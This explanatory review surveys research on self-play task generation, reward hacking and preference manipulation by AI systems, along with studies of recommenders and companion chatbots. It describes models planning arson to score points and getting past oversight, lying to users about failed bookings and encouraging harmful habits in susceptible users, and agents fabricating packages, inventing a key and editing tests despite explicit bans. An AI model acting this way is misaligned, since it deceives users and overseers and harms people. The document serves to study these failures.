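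Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, use the medium-difficulty formula and warn that a proposer trained on it alone often creates false difficulty by writing ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. The formula gives no reward for a task that the solver never gets right, so the flawed tasks that are rewarded presumably have a bad marked answer that the solver sometimes matches by luck.

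The proposer's reward is zero unless the task has the right format, satisfies checks written for that kind of task, and has a marked answer that matches the solver's most common answer. The format rules and checks mostly come from a library of *skills*, which are reusable packages of instructions, examples and checking code. The system revises this library during training.

Requiring the marked answer to match the solver's majority answer makes coin flips less rewarding but doesn't eliminate them. With eight attempts, a coin flip earns about 0.73 on average without this requirement and 0.23 with it. Under the requirement, a sound yes-or-no question that the solver gets right 70 per cent of the time earns about 0.39. It also rejects good questions that most attempts get wrong, which may be the ones the solver most needs to practise.

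Skill Self-Play raised scores by up to 42.9 points on tests of software tool use and up to 12.0 points on logic puzzles. Without the skill library, one model couldn't produce any valid puzzle tasks to train on.

Liu and colleagues use a different check for tasks in simulated homes and phone apps. The proposer has to carry out a task itself before setting it, and the computer saves the final state as the correct answer. This proves that the task is possible, but not that its description is clear. In a room with two identical drawers, for example, the proposer could put a mug in one and tell the solver to put the mug in a drawer. If the computer accepts only the drawer the proposer used, the solver has to guess which one it was, as with a coin flip.

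The method still worked nearly as well as training on human-written tasks. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps, the larger of two models completed 59.67 per cent of tasks after training with the method, compared with 62.65 per cent after training on human-written tasks.

Another option is to reward the proposer for something other than the solve rate. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model write planning problems, such as how to allocate a limited budget, and counted a problem only if standard optimisation software found a best solution. They rewarded the proposer according to the problem's structure, including how many of its constraints affected one another, and adjusted the target to suit the solver's ability. They report that this worked better than rewarding the solve rate.

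### Proving that an answer is correct

Tests cover only some inputs, so a solver's program can pass them and still fail on others. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead used *formal verification*, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. The proposer writes the specification, the solver writes the program and the proof, and training uses only solutions that pass this check.

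The trained model solved 65.6, 25.3 and 16.2 per cent of the problems at the first attempt on the three sets Wilf and colleagues used. Training on the original problems alone gave 34.5, 11.0 and 11.0 per cent. When they trained on every solution without verifying it, each score fell by more than half.

The solver can't earn credit here by guessing, as it could with a coin flip, because it has to prove that its program meets the specification. Wilf and colleagues also gave the proposer little reason to fabricate difficulty, because they didn't train it for reward. Instead, they showed it examples labelled by difficulty and asked it for easy, medium, hard or impossible problems. This gave them only rough control over difficulty. The solver succeeded on 55 per cent of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36 per cent at those meant to be hard. Removing the labels lowered scores by an average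 of 5.6 per cent, far less than removing verification.

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification requires anything useful. If the specification requires only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

### Rewarding tasks that help with something else

The most direct way to test whether a task is useful is to train the solver on it and see whether the solver improves at something else. A method called SOAR trains a copy of the solver on each group of new tasks and tests the copy on reference problems. Training these copies takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* estimates how useful a task is without training a copy.

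It uses *gradients*, which training methods calculate anyway. A gradient lists how much a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its error on some task. If two tasks have gradients that point in the same direction, a small training step on one should also reduce the error on the other. For a small step of size η (eta), the expected improvement on the reference problems is roughly

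η × (g · r)

where g is the new task's gradient, r is the reference problems' gradient, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This number also grows when g is larger, even if its direction is no better, so CompassPlay divides g · r by the lengths of g and r. The proposer's reward is therefore 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For a model with only two parameters and r = (1, 0), a task with g = (3, 4) would earn 3/5 = 0.6, and a task with g = (0, 2) would earn 0.

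A coin flip should earn little on average, because learning to answer "heads" is unlikely to help with the reference problems. CompassPlay doesn't report a direct test of this.

In the main experiment, the model practised on programs, and the reference set was 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions, which the proposer never saw. CompassPlay raised average accuracy by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics compared with the reward from Absolute Zero. The mathematics result is less certain, because each method was run only three times and CompassPlay's results varied by about 2.9 points. Calculating the gradients also increased the computation needed for training by a third. When both methods used the same amount of computation, the gains were about 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

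A proposer that can see the reference problem can exploit this reward by copying it. In a theorem-proving experiment, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the gradient of that proof was the reference. The easiest way to match that gradient was to set the same theorem again, often with only the names changed. By the 75th round, 96 per cent of the eligible tasks were near-copies. With the difficulty reward, copying had fallen below 1 per cent by the 40th round.

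The researchers fixed the copying problem by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem's wording differed from the original's. Copying then stayed below 0.5 per cent in later rounds. With this change, the solver took 93 rounds, and 40 per cent less computing time, to prove as many theorems as it had in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward alone. The main benefit was speed, since after 150 rounds the solver had proved 2,031 theorems with the new reward and 2,010 with the old one. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty.

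### Where the checks come from

Every one of these remedies relies on something that the proposer can't change, but each leaves some decisions to the model.

| Method | What the proposer can't change | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The Python program that runs each task | Whether the task is worth learning |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Existing software and its tests | Which code to break, and which tests to use |
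| Skill Self-Play | Format rules and the proposer's current set of checks | The marked answer, the solver's votes and later changes to the checks |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | The proof checker | Whether the specification is useful |
| CompassPlay in coding | Python and 32 solved mathematics problems | Which tasks to try |

The first four mainly establish that a task or its solution is valid. CompassPlay's reference problems, which someone still has to choose, also give evidence that a task is useful, but only for the kind of mathematics they cover.

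A simple outside check can support a great deal of learning. Wei and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself with only the rules. But winning was the whole purpose of those games, whereas nobody needs a model that can predict the output of its own puzzles. Wei and colleagues argue that a person with nothing but a Python interpreter might master every detail of Python but wouldn't learn what is in the world's existing software, so they trained their model on real software.

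The limitation is more serious for tasks such as writing an essay or proposing a scientific theory, where no program can mark the answer. Yu and colleagues found that research on self-play concentrates on tasks that computers can check. For other tasks, a second model often acts as the judge. Yu and colleagues tested nine such judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. The judges chose the right answer 36 to 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. With a written marking guide, they chose it 64 to 84 per cent of the time.

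A proposer and solver trained against such a judge could learn together to exploit its mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that models, task generators and judges can adapt to one another while results on independent tests stop improving or get worse. Most of the experiments above used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they can't show how well these checks would work against a much more capable proposer.

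## Experiments with language models that create the conditions for reward

In one test scenario, a fire brigade sends a drone through a warehouse after a suspicious overnight fire. A language model controls the drone and earns one point for each hotspot in the heat images it uploads. A check with a handheld camera has just found no hotspots, but the drone carries a small torch and the goods in the warehouse burn easily. The model can earn points by starting the fires it is supposed to look for, as the cleaning robot does by tipping over a bin.

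*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (Dunn, Nishimura-Gasparian et al., 2025) used a language model to generate 8,993 tasks of this kind. The drone exists only as text. The prompt explains the task, the reward and the available commands, and the model replies once with the commands it wants to run. The prompt also forbids using the torch during a sweep, and the model loses 100 points if a check detects misuse. In some responses the model laid out a plan for arson, while in others it flew the sweep as ordered, uploaded images without hotspots and scored zero.

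Dunn and colleagues designed the scenario so that the hack was available. The prompt supplies the torch, states that nothing else in the building can get hot enough to count in the time allowed, and explains what the reward depends on. They added irrelevant commands and documents to make the opportunity less obvious, but suggest that models may still treat the torch as Chekhov's gun, an object that must be used because the story has introduced it.

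The reward has the same fault as one that scores a vacuum agent by the dirt it collects. If the reward were for an accurate heat map, the agent would gain nothing by setting fires, because a correct report of no hotspots would score as high as a correct report of five.

### From minor hacks to serious ones

Dunn and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to reward hack when little is at stake will also do so when the harm is serious. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 750 of the highest-scoring answers to tasks in which any hack did only minor harm. Half of these tasks included some form of oversight. On tasks where a hack required serious harm and had to get past oversight, the model hacked successfully in 28 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 78 per cent afterwards.

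In a second experiment, none of the training tasks had any oversight, so the examples never showed the model how to get past it. Its success rate on the same kind of test still rose from 23 to 50 per cent. The success rate of a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, hardly changed.

GPT-4.1 learned reward hacking by copying examples that another model wrote, not by trial and error. The tasks also cover many kinds of hack. The results are evidence that reward hacking learned on one task carries over to others, but the 78 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often the model would light a fire.

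Some models hacked without fine-tuning. On the serious-harm tasks with oversight, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini hacked more than half the time, while GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so less than 10 per cent of the time. All of these models date from 2025.

The models may have thought the prompts were tests or puzzles. Dunn and colleagues read 15 samples of written reasoning from Gemini 3 Pro and 15 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro called the task an alignment test in 8 samples and some other kind of simulation in 4, and it often reasoned that simulated harm doesn't matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called it an alignment test in 10 samples, yet it rarely hacked. Suspecting a test may have made Gemini 3 Pro more likely to hack and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely, so the hacking rates are not a good guide to what a model would do with a real drone.

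### Writing the tests and then the code

The drone model acts only once, but in other experiments the model's first action changes the situation it faces when it acts again. For *MONA*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to write ten tests for a program, each with an input and the expected output, and then to write the program. In the first turn, the model earned up to 1 point for tests that another language model judged valid and correct, whether or not they covered a good range of cases. In the second turn, it earned up to 1 point depending on how many of its own tests the program passed.

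Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list. Ten varied tests might receive a reward of 0.9 for correctness, and the program might pass 60 per cent of them, for a total reward of 1.5. Ten tests in which the largest number is always 7 are just as correct, but a program that always prints 7 passes all of them, for a total of 1.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts both rewards when it adjusts the first turn, so it favours the easy tests. The model is like a proposer that also receives the solver's reward.

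To remedy this, the researchers adjusted the model's behaviour in each turn using only that turn's reward. The varied tests and the easy ones both earn 0.9 in the first turn, so training no longer favours the easy ones.

On its own, this would leave the model with no reason to prepare for anything. The method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the second half deals with this problem. An overseer scores each action by how useful it is likely to be later, and training favours the action a in situation s that has the highest value of

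r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval. Ordinary training would use the rewards that later arrive in place of A. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step. In the programming task, the score for correct tests served as approval.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, then programs that didn't solve the full problem. It did well on its own tests but badly on a better set that it never saw. The model trained with MONA did worse on its own tests but better on the hidden ones. Both models' work was scored in the same way, and both tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

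The researchers repeated the comparison ten times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, they had to make the task artificially hard by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this instruction affected what the model tried during training.

### A loan application and a blocked camera

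In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made each decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on the applicant's nationality, and to use that difference in its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's score fell sharply, while the score of the model trained with MONA didn't change. This is a borderline case of manufacturing, because the first turn creates an opportunity for the second only by preserving information that the model was supposed to remove.

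The third experiment used a simple agent on a small grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two boxes. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. Agents that counted only the present step, with approval based on the intended way to play, pushed in one box and stopped. Blocking a camera is closer to tampering than to manufacturing an opportunity, but in both cases an early step earns nothing except the chance to score later.

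*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from results the DeepMind team released for a neural-network version of this game. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases and played as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

### What the overseer has to foresee

The 99.9 per cent figure depends on ideal approval, which the researchers calculated from the intended strategy. Heath replaced this with approval from a model that had learned to predict whether a step would lead to intended play or to a hack. The best version never hacked, but it played as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time and mostly failed to finish the task. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the failures to too little training. Because the agent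 was so poor at the task, the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval would prevent hacking.

Basing approval on what happens next can bring the hack back, although it would be easier. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the result was used as approval for the rewritten application. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the fixed copy reacted to it. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer before anyone knows how it turned out.

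This gives the method one advantage over a general penalty for changing the world. An overseer can approve when a tutor sets hard exercises or an alarm makes drivers brake, because she understands why these actions help. She can also withhold approval from a tutor who drives weak pupils away. But the agent still has an incentive to mislead her about which changes are good.

She can also approve only what she understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. The researchers said that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' hacks. They proposed it for more capable systems.

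MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write varied tests honestly and then write a program that recognises the ten inputs and prints the ten expected answers. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with copying also suggest that if developers trained twenty models with MONA and kept the one with the highest total score, they would be selecting for easy tests again, even though each model's training was myopic.

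### Users who reward bad advice

The most direct experiments on changing what people want used simulated people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on ratings from users played by other language models. They repeatedly collected the conversations that users rated highest and lowest and trained the model to produce more of the first kind and fewer of the second.

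Much of what the model learned was to encourage desires that users already had. In simulated therapy sessions, for example, it learned to support users who wanted approval for a harmful habit. In two other settings, it learned to change users' decisions.

In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, and they then rated the model's next reply more highly. Training taught the model to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The model manufactured an opportunity for reward by encouraging the choice that led to higher ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

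In the other setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user and the booking tool failed. Users gave low ratings when the model admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, for instance because of the weather. A user who no longer wants to travel won't complain that the booking failed. Zinke's preference adjustment machine similarly deletes desires that are hard to satisfy.

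It isn't plausible that every user would reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users responding in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. If it had encouraged everyone, it would have lost the approval of the other 98 per cent. An auditor who sampled a hundred conversations at random would expect only two with susceptible users.

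Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data as a safeguard did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. The examples did improve the model's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to talk users out of travelling instead of lying about the booking. The filter could detect a false statement more easily than a discouraging remark about the weather. Byrd's spoofing detector had the same weakness.

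*PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic, less varied and less natural than real ones. If real users are less easily pleased, a model would gain less from flattering them. But the result with 2 per cent of users requires only that a small minority reward harmful advice and that the model can tell who they are, so typical people needn't behave like the simulation.

### Winning customers, votes and clicks

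Companies have commercial reasons to train models on audience reactions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of this audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

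The table compares each model before and after training with text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement. GPT-4o judged deception, which means misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
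|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to remain truthful. The increases look larger as relative changes. El and Zou report that a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, which corresponds to the rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for Qwen's posts. They also pair a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing in their summary, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained without text feedback and the marketing figure from Llama trained with it. For elections, they pair Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3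 per cent rise in disinformation.

El and Zou also showed real people sales pitches from the two versions of Llama and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, close to the simulated result. This supports using simulated customers to measure a pitch's appeal, at least for this model, though the participants did not have to spend any money.

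The sales models mostly misdescribe products instead of making customers want them. In one example, Llama or Qwen is selling a sports watch case, and after training its pitch mentions a "soft and flexible silicone material" that doesn't appear in the product description. A customer who wants a silicone case may buy this one and be disappointed. This is ordinary false advertising, unlike Galbraith's case, in which the customer gets what the advertising made him want.

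The experiment also gave the models little chance to profit from a lasting change in taste. Each simulated person read two messages and chose one, and no later sale depended on whether that person's tastes had changed. The campaign statements come closer to creating a desire. One statement written after training described an "assault on our Constitution" by the radical left and presented the candidate as a defender. A voter who believes the Constitution is under attack has a new reason to want a defender. Populist language of this kind rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent of Qwen's statements and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent of Llama's. El and Zou didn't measure whether the simulated voters became more afraid, so the gain in votes might have had other causes.

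### Building the missing package

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fooling an audience from changing what a check examines. The second category includes rewriting tests and tampering with tools or records. Agents that install software can do something similar by building what a check is meant to detect.

A program usually needs other packages of code, called *dependencies*, to run. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, gave agents programs whose dependencies they couldn't obtain, for example because a package was on a company server they couldn't reach. The correct response was to report that the program couldn't be set up. An agent could make the tests pass only by writing a fake package or changing the tests.

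Matter also tried the agents on real software projects, where they got the same credit for a passing test whether they found what was missing or fabricated it. In three projects, he removed a component that was available from a public source, so an honest solution existed, and an agent called SetupX found and restored it. In a fourth, he added a test that required a secret key the agent couldn't get. SetupX searched for the key, tried to guess it, then invented one and changed the test to expect it.

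Telling the agent not to fabricate dependencies helped only somewhat. Without a ban, SetupX running on the model Qwen3.5-Plus fabricated the package in all 16 runs. With an explicit ban in its prompt, it did so in 15 of 24. In some runs, the agent mentioned the ban and then broke it. In one, it wrote that creating the package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR in which a model reward hacked in 80 per cent of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and asking the model to use only methods that the designer probably intended raised the rate to 95 per cent.

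Matter then built a simpler agent to compare safeguards. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with a fabricated pass. The general policy prohibited reward hacking but didn't mention replacing missing packages.

| Safeguard | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| General policy | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
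| Policy that names fake packages | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that names fake packages, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Ban in the main prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Ban in the main prompt, and a report that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

The most effective safeguards combined a ban on the specific act with another way for the agent to finish. With only the ban in its prompt, Qwen usually didn't cheat, but it kept working until it reached the limit of 60 steps. When it could end the run by reporting the problem, it did so in 15 of 16 runs. When a program's dependencies could be obtained, both models still set it up every time, so the safeguards didn't prevent honest work.

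After Matter changed how SetupX issued commands, the same combination reduced the agent's fabrication from 15 of 16 runs to none. With another agent, Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still passed after that change. The number fell to zero only when he also replaced Repo2Run's prompt and removed a reminder to make the tests pass that appeared after every step.

These agents received no training during the experiment, so the results show how they respond to instructions, not how they acquired the behaviour. The comparison of safeguards covers only two models and two missing packages. After one agent remarked that an earlier version looked like a test, Matter made the programs more convincing. Without safeguards, both models still fabricated the missing package every time.

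A similar case occurred by accident in the testing of a model for *Tmax* (2026). An agent meant to extract figures from financial documents deleted the originals by mistake. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the invoice data by hand, but the run scored zero.

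## Studies of real people using recommender systems and chatbots

Suppose a news site shows a reader more and more crime stories, until she starts looking for them herself and visits twice as often. A critic might be making any of three claims. The first is that the site changed what she wants, rather than discovering an interest she already had. The second is that the site gains from the change. The third and strongest is that the site changed her because its training favoured recommendations that make people visit more often.

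Experimenters can test whether a feed changes people by randomly assigning them to different feeds. To test whether the site gains, they also have to show that the changed readers engage with it more than they would have if they hadn't changed. Neither result shows why the site recommends what it does. Lankireddy and colleagues' simulated recommender, for example, changed its users' tastes without being rewarded for it.

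### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many sites show customers a prediction of how much they will like something and later ask them to rate it. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the prediction affects the rating. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five. Some of them first saw a prediction of their own rating, which the experimenters had made up. The average rating was 3.48 among people who saw a prediction of 4.5, 2.78 among those who saw 1.5, and 3.22 among those who saw no prediction.

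The gap was similar when people saw the prediction after watching the episode, so the prediction probably affected the rating they chose more than their enjoyment. The gap also depended on trust in the system. When the experimenters told people that the system was in an early stage of development, the gap shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

In another of the experiments, 61 people rated jokes while seeing a real recommender's predictions, some of which the experimenters had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 stars. Each star added or removed shifted people's ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. Displaying predictions can therefore make a recommender look more accurate. If a prediction is one star too high, seeing it raises the person's rating by about 0.35 stars, so the measured error falls from 1 star to about 0.65.

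The recommender clearly gains in this case, but it's less clear that anyone's preferences have changed. Someone who gives a sitcom an extra half star may be no more likely to watch the next episode, so this is closer to tampering with the score than to creating a new preference.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Political opinions aren't quite wants either, but they affect what people choose to watch, and two large recent studies measured them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, on a website built to look like YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. The lists came from YouTube's real recommendations, but the researchers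 adjusted the mix so that either two of the four videos (a balanced list) or three (a slanted list) took the same side as the one the person had just watched.

Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the policy about a week beforehand and again immediately afterwards.

The slanted lists changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. The change in the lists alone would have shifted the choices of people picking at random by about 12 points. But opinions hardly moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

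The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. They also showed that people's opinions could change in 23 minutes. Among moderates, starting with a conservative video instead of a liberal one had effects two or three times as large as the smallest the researchers could reliably detect from the lists.

Viewing time changed much more than opinions did. Slanted lists kept one group of moderates on the site 7.3 minutes longer and led another group to leave 4.9 minutes sooner. Liu and colleagues suggest that the second group still leaned somewhat liberal and disliked being offered so many conservative videos. Viewing time can apparently rise or fall a lot without any change in users' opinions, so higher engagement isn't evidence that a recommender has changed its users.

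In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos, some of which became steadily more extreme. Liu and colleagues report only minimal shifts in opinion across all four experiments. They also describe an experiment by Haroon and colleagues that followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudging these users towards balanced news changed what they watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

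Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither result rules out an effect from years of viewing or a large effect on a few susceptible people. They also compared two recommenders with each other but did not test having no recommender.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment on a real platform. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users of X to one of its two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. The chronological feed shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows. The algorithmic feed reorders posts, hides some, and adds others from accounts the user doesn't follow.

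About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged than those who stayed, by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). Their views on policy and current events also moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, about 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Switching had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

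People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one ended the study with much the same opinions as those who kept the algorithmic feed, so switching the algorithm off didn't have the opposite effect to switching it on.

Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Of the people who switched it on, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who didn't. Their chronological feeds also contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the other group's. Someone who then turns the algorithm off keeps getting those posts.

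The researchers didn't turn the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people, so they never observed whether one person's opinions changed and stayed changed. The algorithmic feed was X's default, and people who had chosen the chronological one may respond differently to both feeds than people who kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but the two groups could still differ in other ways, such as their desire for control.

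If the explanation is right, a chronological feed is a poor inaction baseline for people who have already used the algorithm, because it includes posts from accounts the algorithm led them to. Comparing the two feeds would then understate the algorithm's influence. This may be why an earlier study, which replaced Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election, found no detectable effect on political attitudes.

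It's harder to say whether X gained from changing people's opinions. The algorithm raised engagement, but it also showed people posts that were more popular, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 on the chronological feed. People may have used X more because the posts were more entertaining rather than because they had become more conservative. The new follows are a better candidate for a manufactured opportunity, since each one gives X a supply of posts that the user has asked to see.

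The experiment also can't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Those posts may have attracted more engagement, or Elon Musk, the platform's owner, may have preferred them. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform, so his preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

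### Engagement and what people say they want

People may engage with posts they would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and asked users about the posts in each. The engagement-based ranking showed them more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but could reinforce echo chambers.

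A gap between what people click on and what they say they want suggests that engagement is a poor measure of value. It isn't evidence that the feed created the urge to click, because people may have found insults hard to ignore long before they joined Twitter. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched the algorithm on also used X more, but their life satisfaction didn't measurably change.

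### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish *liking* something, the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but people with addictions may want something more and more while enjoying it less. This effect in chatbot users would be the clearest sign of a manufactured need, because they would keep coming back to something they enjoyed less.

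In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in randomised trials. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second group of 1,506 people had only one conversation.

The researchers controlled how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship by adding a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity. The chatbot ranged from cold and formal at one extreme to joking, expressing emotions and claiming to have had experiences of its own at the other. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five versions, and to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK politics.

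The table compares versions that sought a relationship with versions that avoided one. Participants gave their answers on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Average difference | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Little change |
| They felt understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
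| They were sad when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| They intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

On average, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbots less over time but became sadder to leave them. A single conversation had no significant effect on whether people intended to seek AI companionship a month later, so the effect seems to need repeated use. The chatbots improved people's mood briefly, but after four weeks their relationship-seeking had made no discernible difference to people's emotional or social health, which makes them more like Parfit's drug than Hayek's novels.

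There are reasons to doubt that this was a manufactured need. Sadness also rose among people who talked to the cold chatbots, and most of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Some participants may just have been sorry that a month-long routine was ending. The trial also fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so anyone who came to want it more couldn't show it by coming back more often.

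Kirk and colleagues did include one test of behaviour. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. They were about twice as likely to do so as people in a separate trial who had only one conversation, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials. But people said goodbye to relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots at similar rates overall.

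The researchers also classified each participant by how their answers changed. For 23.0 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell. That is fewer than the roughly 28 per cent expected by chance if the two changes were unrelated, since wanting rose for about 68 per cent of all participants and liking fell for about 41 per cent.

The comparison between chatbots is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed personal and emotional topics, about one more person showed it for every 11.

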